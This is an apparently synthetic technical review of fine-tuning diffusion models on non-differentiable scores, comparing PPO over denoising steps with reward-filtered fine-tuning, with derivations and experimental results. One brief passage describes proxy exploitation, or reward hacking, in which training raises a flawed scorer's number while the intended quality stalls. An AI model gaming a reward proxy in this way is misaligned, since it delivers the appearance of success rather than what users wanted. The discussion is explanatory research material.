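# Training diffusion models on a non-differentiable score: PPO through the denoising steps compared with reward-filtered fine-tuning

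## Diffusion models, oracles without gradients, and the two training routes

A diffusion model is a generative neural network that makes an image, a molecule or some other object by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Ordinary training aims only to make it imitate examples. Users often want something more specific, such as a picture that matches its prompt or a molecule that binds tightly to a given protein. A program can often score a finished output for this, but the score is just a number that doesn't show which changes to the output would raise it. Two families of methods train diffusion models on such scores. One applies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the individual denoising steps. The other, reward-filtered fine-tuning, samples from the model, keeps the best-scoring outputs and trains on them as if they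 were ordinary data.

### Noising, denoising and the missing likelihood

The standard formulation is the one that Ho, Jain and Abbeel gave in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), and Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, still begin their survey of the field from it. A fixed forward process takes a training example $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps:

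$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big),$$

where the $\beta_t$ are small numbers chosen in advance. Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so one can jump to any noise level directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

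Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased $\beta_t$ from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, the original image retains about 0.6% of its amplitude, so $x_T$ is effectively pure noise.

Training teaches a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to undo this. It receives the noisy sample $x_t$, the step number $t$ and, in a conditional model, a context $c$ such as a text prompt, and it has to guess the noise that went in. The denoising loss is the squared error of the guess:

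$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\big\|^2.$$

Each training step needs one example, one random noise level and one pass through the network. The loss takes little compute because training doesn't require running the whole chain of denoising steps.

The denoising loss is close to a likelihood but is not one. Ho and colleagues started from a variational upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the data, then dropped the weights that the bound puts on different noise levels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this cut the FID (a distance between generated and real images, lower being better) from 13.51 to 3.17, while the bound itself got slightly worse. Lowering the denoising loss on a sample, as reward-filtered fine-tuning does, therefore tends to make that sample more probable, but the loss does not measure by how much.

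To generate, the model draws $x_T$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and then takes $T$ random steps, each of them Gaussian:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

The mean follows from the noise guess by a fixed formula,

$$\mu_\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\Big),$$

and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ is a constant for each step. The sequence $x_T, x_{T-1}, \dots, x_0$ is the denoising trajectory. The log-density that the model assigns to one step of it, the per-step log-probability, is simple: $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. One pass through the network yields it, along with its gradient with respect to the weights.

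The probability of the finished sample is another matter. Many different trajectories can end in the same $x_0$, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}.$$

This integral runs over $T$ intermediate samples, each with as many dimensions as the image itself, and it has no closed form. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) notes that the likelihood of a finished text is easy to compute for a language model that writes one token at a time, and that the usual reinforcement-learning methods for language models depend on it. Both routes for diffusion models avoid needing the likelihood of the finished image. PPO uses the exact probabilities of the individual denoising steps, while reward-filtered fine-tuning uses the denoising loss,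 which can be computed without any probabilities.

Many current image generators are flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. They follow a deterministic path from noise to image, so their steps have no Gaussian density to evaluate. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes each step Gaussian by replacing the deterministic path with a random one that has the same distribution of samples at every noise level.

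### Oracles

Researchers in molecular design call a scoring procedure an oracle. Here the word has a broader meaning: any procedure that takes a finished sample and returns a numerical score but no usable gradient. Scoring one sample once is an oracle call.

The simplest example of a non-differentiable score is file size. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) generated images at a fixed resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, compressed each one as a JPEG and based the reward on the number of bytes. One task rewarded smaller files and another rewarded larger ones. They chose file size because captions almost never mention it, which makes it hard to control through a prompt. JPEG compression rounds coefficients and the reward counts whole bytes, and neither operation has a useful derivative.

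A text reader is a more practical oracle. Liu and colleagues prompted an image model for signs with particular words, read the text in each image, and set the reward to $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$. Here $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that renders OPEN as OPFN scores 0.75.

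Some oracles in chemistry run a physical calculation. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation*, computed the root mean square of the forces on a generated molecule's atoms, which is near zero when the molecule is in a stable shape. They calculated the forces with either an accurate quantum-mechanical method or a much faster approximate one called xTB. Anil and colleagues used a cruder stability test that gives 1 to a stable molecule and 0 to an unstable one. Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (2026), in *Fine-tuning Pocket-Aware Diffusion Models via Denoising Policy Optimization*, used docking software, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds in a protein's pocket, together with scores for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis.

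Another model can also judge the images. Black and colleagues asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, what was happening in each generated image, and rewarded the image according to how closely the answer matched the prompt in meaning. Although LLaVA is a neural network, gradients cannot pass through its answer because the answer is a string of discrete words.

Oracle calls vary widely in time and expense. Xue and colleagues trained on 32 molecules per update for 100 updates per protein, and each docking call took about 20 milliseconds. Docking therefore took roughly one minute of a 26-minute run, and the diffusion model used most of the rest. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) uses its oracle as a stand-in for an expensive laboratory assay and compares methods at a fixed number of oracle calls. A learned ranking that takes little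 compute decides which candidates to send to the oracle. Black and colleagues likewise plotted reward against the number of oracle calls, reasoning that scoring becomes the limiting factor in many applications. The better method may therefore depend on whether each score takes milliseconds of docking or a week in the laboratory.

When a reward is differentiable, its gradient can flow back through the denoising steps into the model's weights. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) credits this direct backpropagation with the strongest results in computer vision, but it can't be applied directly to an oracle that has no gradient. One option is to first train a differentiable imitation of the oracle, and *TDM-R1* (2026) does something similar for models that sample in very few steps. As Uehara, Zhao and colleagues point out in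 *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), this requires collecting data and building a good imitation, even when the accurate score is already available. Whether a reward is handled as non-differentiable is also partly a choice, since Black and colleagues treated their aesthetic-quality predictor as a black box although it is a small differentiable model. Much of the evidence on the two routes comes from scorers like that one.

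An oracle's score is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. File size is an exception because it was itself the goal of that experiment. The text reader's score stands in for legible lettering, but according to *TextPecker* (2026), existing readers silently correct malformed letters and so give bad lettering a good score. Docking scores tend to favour large molecules, which have more surface to make contact with. Proxy exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimisation, occurs when the proxy rises while the thing it stands for stalls or gets worse. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes image reward models as especially vulnerable to it.

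### The objective and the pull towards the pretrained model

The plain goal is to maximise the expected score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\,[\,r(x_0, c)\,],$$

where $r$ is the oracle and $p(c)$ is whatever distribution of prompts the trainer picks. Taken literally, this objective has an unattractive solution. For each prompt the best model produces the single highest-scoring output, over and over, whatever it looks like. If the oracle is a proxy, that output may well be one of its mistakes.

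The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from its pretrained version, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The charge is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)]$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $p$ favours samples that $p_{\text{ref}}$ finds improbable. With the prompt left out for brevity, the regularised objective is

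$$\max_p\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

and its optimum has a closed form:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\alpha\big).$$

This follows from moving the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into $\alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is largest when $p = p^*$. The optimum is thus the pretrained distribution with each sample reweighted according to its score, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a sign that scores 0.2 higher than another on the text-reader scale gains a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, in relative probability. The optimum approaches the pretrained distribution as $\alpha$ grows, and approaches that of the plain objective as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. A sample that the pretrained model could never produce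 keeps probability zero at any positive $\alpha$.

For a diffusion model, the penalty in this formula is the marginal KL, measured on finished samples. Computing it directly requires the probability of a finished sample, which is intractable. The trajectory KL, measured on whole denoising trajectories, can be computed as a sum over steps of $\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$, averaged over the model's own trajectories. It is never smaller than the marginal KL because, as Zaballa and Hui (2026) explain in *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference Under Simulator Misspecification*, the finished sample is only one part of the trajectory, and discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The trajectory KL also penalizes differences between denoising paths, even when two models reach the same images.

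Swapping one penalty for the other can also change the optimum. Uehara and colleagues state a theorem that the trajectory version still leads to $p^*$, but their formulation lets training adjust the distribution of the starting noise as well as the steps. Ordinary samplers always draw the starting noise from a fixed $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. Some starting points lead to better outputs than others, and if training cannot make those points more likely, the model's final distribution differs somewhat from $p^*$. Anil and colleagues call this the initial value function bias problem and give it as a reason to prefer methods that control the marginal KL.

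### The two routes

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Data are on-policy when the current policy generated them, and off-policy when they come from an older version or another source. The simplest gradient estimates are valid only for on-policy data. Black and colleagues point out that the basic estimator therefore permits only one update per batch, because the update changes the model and the batch is no longer on-policy. Discarding a batch after one update is wasteful if every sample requires an oracle call.

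In the PPO route, the policy is the denoising step. The state is the noisy sample $x_t$ with its prompt and step number, the action is the choice of $x_{t-1}$, and the only reward is the oracle's score of the final sample $x_0$. Training samples a batch of trajectories, scores their endpoints, and adjusts the weights to make the steps of above-average trajectories more probable and those of below-average ones less probable. PPO adds a correction that allows several updates on the same batch, and it limits the benefit of changing a step's probability too far during those updates. Black and colleagues named their version denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), and much later work, including Flow-GRPO, uses the same decision process. The method needs random steps with a computable density, and it needs the intermediate samples as well as the final one. Each image takes dozens to hundreds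 of denoising steps, so sampling takes a lot of compute even before the oracle scores anything.

Reward-filtered fine-tuning treats the production of a whole sample as a single action. It draws a batch from the model, scores it, keeps the highest-scoring samples and trains on them with the ordinary denoising loss. Anil and colleagues kept the best 10 of 100 images in one experiment. The trainer can stop after one round or sample again from the improved model. The method does not need step probabilities or stored trajectories, and it works with any sampler. Black and colleagues object that the denoising loss only bounds the likelihood, so training on selected samples optimises the expected reward "only very approximately". Anil and colleagues show that the distribution of the selected samples exactly solves the KL-regularised problem with the marginal KL and a reshaped reward. The two claims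 are compatible because the exact result describes the selected samples, while the approximation arises in fitting the model to them.

A more practical worry is that selection can only work with what the model already produces. Ma and colleagues and Uehara and colleagues make this point about rejection sampling from a fixed pretrained model. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning reduce the problem but don't remove it, and PPO is also partly limited by what the model can already produce. The pretrained model that Black and colleagues used never produced a dolphin riding a bike. They concluded that training on this prompt alone would hardly have improved the results, and that the results improved only because the model carried over what it had learned from other prompts.

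## PPO over the denoising steps

Most later methods that use PPO keep the structure of DDPO (Black et al.) but change the baseline, the penalty for deviating from the pretrained model, or how the reward is distributed across the denoising steps.

### The denoising decision process

For a prompt $c$, Black and colleagues define the state, the action and the policy as

$$s_t = (c, t, x_t), \qquad a_t = x_{t-1}, \qquad \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c).$$

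An episode begins at $t = T$ with a prompt from $p(c)$ and noise from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The action already is the next noisy sample, so it leads with certainty to the state $(c, t-1, x_{t-1})$. The episode ends after $T$ actions, and only the last one earns a reward:

$$R(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} r(x_0, c) & \text{if } t = 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > 1. \end{cases}$$

Black and colleagues attach the reward to $t = 0$ and start their sums there, which is off by one because the last action starts from $x_1$ and produces $x_0$. Fan, Watkins and colleagues independently developed an equivalent process in *DPOK*. They number the steps upwards from the noise, which correctly puts the reward on the last of the $T$ actions.

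With no other rewards and no discount, a trajectory's total reward is the oracle's score of $x_0$. Maximising the expected total reward is therefore the same as maximising $J(\theta)$, the expected score of the model's outputs.

The environment in this process is deterministic after the starting noise, so all later randomness comes from the policy. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the separate action and treats fine-tuning as direct control of the transition probabilities, with a penalty for moving them away from the pretrained ones. It still derives a policy gradient and a PPO rule.

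### From the policy gradient to the clipped objective

For a fixed prompt, the expected score is an integral over whole trajectories. Only the trajectory density depends on the weights, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int r(x_0, c)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, dx_{0:T} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_0, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) \,\big],$$

where the second equality uses $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. The density of a trajectory is a product of the starting noise density and $T$ step densities. Its logarithm is a sum, and the starting noise does not depend on $\theta$. This leaves

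$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big].$$

This is the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE. (Here "score" is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-density, not the oracle's score.) The reward appears only as a number that multiplies the sum, so the oracle needs no gradient. Fan and colleagues' conditions for the formula concern smoothness in the model's weights, not in the image, so the formula still holds when the oracle counts whole bytes.

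Each denoising step samples $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient of the log-density with respect to the weights is then $z_t/\sigma_t$ multiplied by the derivative of $\mu_\theta$. The update moves the predicted mean in the direction of $z_t$ if the reward multiplier is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, so the model learns to repeat random deviations that preceded good scores.

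This estimator permits only one update per batch. To make more, DDPO compares the current weights $\theta$ with the weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ that generated the batch. The importance ratio of a step is

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)},$$

and the importance-weighted gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t(\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big].$$

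Black and colleagues write this as an equality, but it is exact only when $\theta = \theta_{\text{old}}$. An exact correction would weight each trajectory by the product of all its ratios. That product is hard to work with because it can become very large or very small. Fifty ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 117, and fifty of 0.9 to about 0.005. DDPO weights each step by only its own ratio. This corrects for the choice made at that step, but not for the fact that the noisy sample $x_t$ and all the later steps come from the old model. The error is small while the two models are close, and Black and colleagues note that the estimate becomes inaccurate as the models diverge.

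PPO therefore limits the reward for moving apart. Because $\rho_t \nabla \log p_\theta = \nabla \rho_t$, the expression above is the gradient of the sum of $\rho_t\, r$. PPO replaces the raw reward with an advantage $A$ and maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big) \Big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a step from a trajectory with $A = 1$, raising the step's probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the term stays at 1.2 and its gradient is zero. For $A = -1$, the gradient is zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum matters when a step's probability has moved the wrong way. If $A = 1$ and the ratio has dropped to 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller, so the minimum selects it and its gradient raises the probability again. With clipping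 alone, the gradient would be zero and the term could not correct the drop. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) omits the minimum from one of its displayed objectives but includes it in its pseudo-code.

Gupta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for keeping successive models close. They apply a general bound from reinforcement-learning theory, in which the true improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the importance-weighted objective, minus a penalty proportional to the average distance between the old and new policies. The penalty contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Denoising has no discount, so $\gamma = 1$, which makes this factor infinite and the bound, as they state it, uninformative. The bound supports the general idea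 that large policy changes are risky, but it can't be used to choose $\epsilon$.

### One iteration of DDPO

At the start of each iteration, the current model generates 256 images in 50 denoising steps each. For every image, the trainer stores the prompt, the 51 samples from $x_{50}$ to $x_0$, and the log-probability of each step. Each denoising step counts as one decision, so the batch holds 12,800 decisions. The oracle scores only the 256 finished images, so each score is the training signal for 50 decisions.

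Next, the trainer converts the rewards into advantages. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, then subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation.

The trainer then replays the stored steps without generating new images. It feeds a stored $x_t$ with its prompt and step number to the current network, which outputs the current mean $\mu_\theta$, and uses that mean to compute the log-probability of the stored $x_{t-1}$. Subtracting the stored log-probability from this value gives the logarithm of the importance ratio. The trainer uses the ratio and the advantage to compute the clipped term and its gradient, then sums the gradients over all 50 steps of an image. DDPO splits the 256 images into four minibatches of 64 and updates the weights after each one. During the first minibatch, the weights are still those that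 produced the samples, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. By the fourth, the weights have changed three times, so the ratios can differ from 1 and clipping can take effect. After the fourth update, the trainer discards the batch and samples a new one.

Each image therefore contributes to only one of the four updates, so DDPO uses the importance ratio to update more often but not to reuse images. Black and colleagues also tested the plain score-function version, which makes a single update with all 256 images. It reached slightly lower rewards for the same number of oracle calls, and they attributed the difference to the number of updates. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) allows several passes over each batch. It uses PPO to train a copy of a diffusion model to generate images in only a few steps, and the reward is the similarity between the copy's image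 and the original model's.

Replaying steps one at a time keeps memory use low. Backpropagation through the sampler has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step it passes through, and Fan and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing policy gradients for large image models. Gupta and colleagues still count three networks in memory for PPO: the current model, a reference model and the reward model. PPO can compute the ratio from stored log-probabilities without a copy of the old model, but a KL penalty requires the pretrained model's predictions. Tighkhorshid and colleagues avoid keeping a second copy for these by training only a small add-on to the network, called a low-rank adapter, and switching it off when they need the pretrained prediction.

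The split of compute between sampling and scoring differs greatly between applications. DDPO took about four hours on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips to process 50,000 images, or about 195 iterations. For molecules, Zhou and colleagues sampled 512 trajectories of 1,000 steps per iteration, or 512,000 decisions for 512 oracle calls. With the accurate quantum-mechanical oracle, they used 13 H100 GPUs for the model and 500 CPU cores for scoring. With the xTB approximation, scoring needed only 15 cores. The CPUs scored each batch of molecules while the GPUs generated the next. Molecules so distorted that the force calculation failed received a fixed reward of −5.

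### One reward for many decisions

Every step of a trajectory receives the same multiplier. If the model is drawing a sign, settles early on a layout with a letter missing, and then renders the remaining letters crisply, the low score makes all of these steps less probable, including the good rendering. This mistake averages out over enough trajectories, because crisp rendering also occurs in images that score well. The score-function gradient is correct in expectation, but the estimate from a single batch is noisy.

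A baseline removes part of the noise. For any quantity $b$ that does not depend on the choice of $x_{t-1}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \,\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\, dx_{t-1} = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

so subtracting $b$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. To see why it helps, imagine an oracle that gives every image a 5. There is nothing to learn and the true gradient is zero. The raw estimate, however, is 5 times a sum of $T$ random vectors. These vectors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the noise variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Subtracting 5 from every reward removes all of it. Real rewards vary between images, so some noise always remains. Tighkhorshid and colleagues cite this growth as one of the pressures that limited the number of steps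 in their fast models, for which they chose eight steps on one dataset and five on the other.

#### Baselines from groups of images

DDPO's running mean combines rewards from many iterations, and therefore from many versions of the model. As the model improves, older rewards pull the baseline below the current average. Gupta and colleagues instead sample $K$ trajectories for the same prompt in the same iteration and compare each image with the others. Their method is called LOOP, for leave-one-out PPO, and its advantage for image $i$ is

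$$A^i = r(x_0^i, c) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r(x_0^j, c).$$

The rest is PPO with the clipped objective. In a small test on aesthetic scores, this baseline led to higher rewards than the running mean, and the gap grew later in training.

The main tests used T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives the right colour, shape or texture to the right object. The table gives average rewards on prompts not used in training. Results for trained models are averaged over three runs.

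| Method | Trajectories per prompt | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Stable Diffusion 2 | – | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 |
| Score-function gradient, no baseline | 1 | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| Score-function gradient, per-prompt mean | 1 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| DDPO | 1 | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| LOOP | 2 | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 |
| LOOP | 3 | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 |
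| LOOP | 4 | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

The per-prompt mean clearly helped only on texture, while DDPO's importance weighting and clipping helped on all three. LOOP with four trajectories did best by a wide margin, but Gupta and colleagues measure efficiency in training prompts, and four trajectories per prompt require four oracle calls. With two trajectories, LOOP made twice as many calls as DDPO for about the same result. The experiments therefore do not show which method is better when oracle calls are limited. Their proof that LOOP has lower variance has a similar weakness. It gives a reduction by a factor of $K^2$, but averaging $K$ independent trajectories reduces variance only by a factor of $K$, and any method would gain that from $K$ times as many samples.

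Flow-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues built for flow-matching models, also compares images within a group. Its group-relative advantage is

$$A^i = \frac{r^i - \mathrm{mean}(r^1, \dots, r^K)}{\mathrm{std}(r^1, \dots, r^K)}.$$

All steps of trajectory $i$ share this advantage, which enters the same clipped objective. The mean here includes the image's own reward, so $r^i$ minus the mean equals $(K-1)/K$ times LOOP's advantage. Gupta and colleagues exclude that reward because it biases the gradient, but the bias is harmless because it only rescales every advantage by the same constant. Apart from that constant, the two advantages differ only in the division by the standard deviation.

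Suppose four signs score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 on the text reader. LOOP's advantages are 0.33, 0, 0 and −0.33, and the group-relative ones are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the scores were ten times closer together, LOOP's advantages would be ten times smaller, while the group-relative ones would stay the same. Gupta and colleagues found that LOOP ended with slightly higher aesthetic scores than the group-relative version. They ran this comparison at small scale on an unofficial copy of their base model, so it is weak evidence against dividing by the standard deviation.

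Both group methods learn nothing from a prompt when all its images receive the same score. This matters for oracles that return only pass or fail. If 5% of a model's outputs pass, 81% of groups of four contain no passing image, and scoring those groups produces no gradient. Larger groups or easier prompts reduce the problem.

#### Critics and denoising discounts

PPO in other fields usually trains a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward from the current state, and uses that prediction as the baseline. DDPO, the molecule work of Zhou and colleagues, and ReDiF don't use one. A critic that sees only the prompt would add little, because it would learn the average score for that prompt, which a running mean or the mean over a group of images already estimates.

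Critics are more useful in robotics, where a diffusion model can generate a robot's movements and each generated movement leads to a new situation. Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, place the denoising process inside the robot's own decision process. At each moment the model denoises a short sequence of movements, the robot carries it out, and the environment returns a reward. Their method, DPPO, uses the advantage

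$$A_t = \gamma_{\text{d}}^{\,t-1}\,\big(G - V(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the robot's situation, $G$ the total discounted reward from then on, $V$ the critic, and $t$ the denoising step. The denoising discount $\gamma_{\text{d}}$ is below 1, so the early, noisy steps count for less. With a discount of 0.9, for instance, the step from $x_{10}$ to $x_9$ counts 39% as much as the final step. Unlike a baseline, the discount changes the expected gradient, because it shrinks the early steps' contributions whether or not they mattered. Ren and colleagues accept this for the sake of less noise. They also found that training only the last few steps, and leaving a frozen copy of the pretrained model to do the rest, used less time and memory without lowering the final performance.

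A fixed discount depends only on a step's position. Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*, estimate what each particular step contributed. They train a critic on partly denoised samples, so that it predicts the final reward from what the model has produced so far. In the notation of image generation, its target and the resulting advantage are

$$V_t(x_t, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_0, c) \mid x_t, c \,\big], \qquad A_t = V_{t-1}(x_{t-1}, c) - V_t(x_t, c),$$

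with $V_0$ equal to the reward itself. A step earns the change in expected reward that it brings about. Suppose that the expected score of a sign is 0.6 at the start, that one step settles on a good layout and raises it to 0.9, and that a later step garbles a letter, so that the final score is 0.75. The layout step receives 0.3 and the garbling step −0.15. DDPO would give both the same advantage.

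Sohal and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves the expected gradient unchanged. $V_t(x_t, c)$ can be subtracted from the reward because it is a baseline. The difference is the sum of the advantages from step $t$ to the end. The advantages of later steps average to zero whatever happened before them, so they add only noise to the gradient of step $t$ and can be dropped. The proof assumes a perfect critic. In practice the critic makes errors, so Sohal and colleagues rescale the per-step advantage and the ordinary one to the same spread and add them, instead of replacing the ordinary one. This may reconcile their results with those of Ren and colleagues, who found that training was more stable when the critic received only the robot's situation than when it also received the denoised movement.

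In simulated robot tasks, the per-step signal helped most when the tasks were long. On a two-armed transport task, Sohal and colleagues' method achieved a return of 439, compared with 356 for DPPO, at almost the same success rate, and its median time to completion was 21% shorter. In a kitchen task whose training demonstrations never contained the complete sequence of subtasks, the method completed the whole sequence in 69% of attempts, while DPPO never did. When every demonstration contained the whole sequence, the two methods performed about equally. The derivation is not specific to robots, and image generation is simpler in one respect because the oracle scores each output directly. However, Sohal and colleagues tested only robot control, and in image generation the critic would have to predict a score from an image that is still mostly noise.

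### Adding a KL penalty

DDPO has no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. DPOK adds one by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) - \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\ \|\ p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\big) \Big],$$

in which the sum is the trajectory KL. Its basic version updates the weights once per batch with the gradient estimate

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) - \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\ \|\ p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\big) \Big],$$

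and Fan and colleagues offer importance ratios and clipping as an extension. The estimate leaves out one term of the exact gradient to save computation. The missing term accounts for the effect of the weights on which noisy samples the model visits. Without it, training pulls each step towards the pretrained model, but does not discourage an early step from leading to samples where the later steps will diverge strongly.

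Yang and colleagues keep that effect by building the penalty into the value of each partly denoised sample. In the KL case their advantage is

$$A_t = V_{t-1}(x_{t-1}, c) - \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} - V_t(x_t, c),$$

where $V_t$ is the expected reward minus all the penalties still to come. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the per-step advantage of Sohal and colleagues. An early step that leads towards heavy penalties now loses value for it. They prove that this advantage gives the exact gradient of the penalised objective, and they use it in a clipped PPO update.

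The penalty can go in the reward or in the loss. Tighkhorshid and colleagues subtract it from the clipped objective so that standardising the rewards does not change its strength. They used a weight of 0.02 for a model of small ImageNet pictures and no penalty for Stable Diffusion.

The evidence on whether the KL penalty affects the final reward is limited. Black and colleagues trained DDPO without the penalty on the four prompts from the DPOK experiments and got better scores than those published for DPOK. But they used their own settings and trained one model on all four prompts, whereas Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless cite Black and colleagues for the claim that a KL term makes no difference to final performance. The final reward is also an incomplete test of the penalty, which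 is meant to preserve what the reward does not measure.

### What happens without ratio clipping

Zhou and colleagues trained the same pretrained model on QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small organic molecules, with the clip range $\epsilon$ set to 0.05, 0.2 and 100. An importance ratio is never negative, so with $\epsilon = 100$ clipping begins only when a step has become 101 times as probable as it was at sampling, which in effect switches clipping off. In that run, the reward rose quickly at first, but later the model's divergence from the pretrained one spiked, and the reward became unstable and collapsed. With 0.05 and 0.2, training was smooth and the share of stable molecules rose steadily. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.2 as the better balance between speed and stability.

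Gupta and colleagues compared PPO with and without clipping on the colour, shape and texture tasks. Without clipping, the reward also improved at first, but training was less stable and ended at a lower reward on all three tasks, and the gap widened in the later epochs. They used a clip range of 0.0001, the same as DDPO's. Zhou and colleagues used 0.2, which is 2,000 times larger. The right size depends partly on how an implementation computes the log-probabilities.

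In both experiments, early training looked fine without clipping, so the problem could easily go unnoticed in a short trial run. The late failure fits the derivation, because once the current model has moved far from the one that sampled the batch, the per-step ratios no longer correct for the difference and the gradient becomes increasingly wrong. Each bad update also affects the samples for the next batch.

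Clipping compares the current model only with the one that produced the latest batch, so it does not keep the model near its pretrained version. The reference changes with every iteration, and many small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Tighkhorshid and colleagues therefore combine clipping with a KL penalty. In their experiments, image quality depended strongly on the clip range when they trained all the weights, but was similar across clip ranges when they trained only a low-rank adapter.

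## Per-step log-probabilities and methods that do without them

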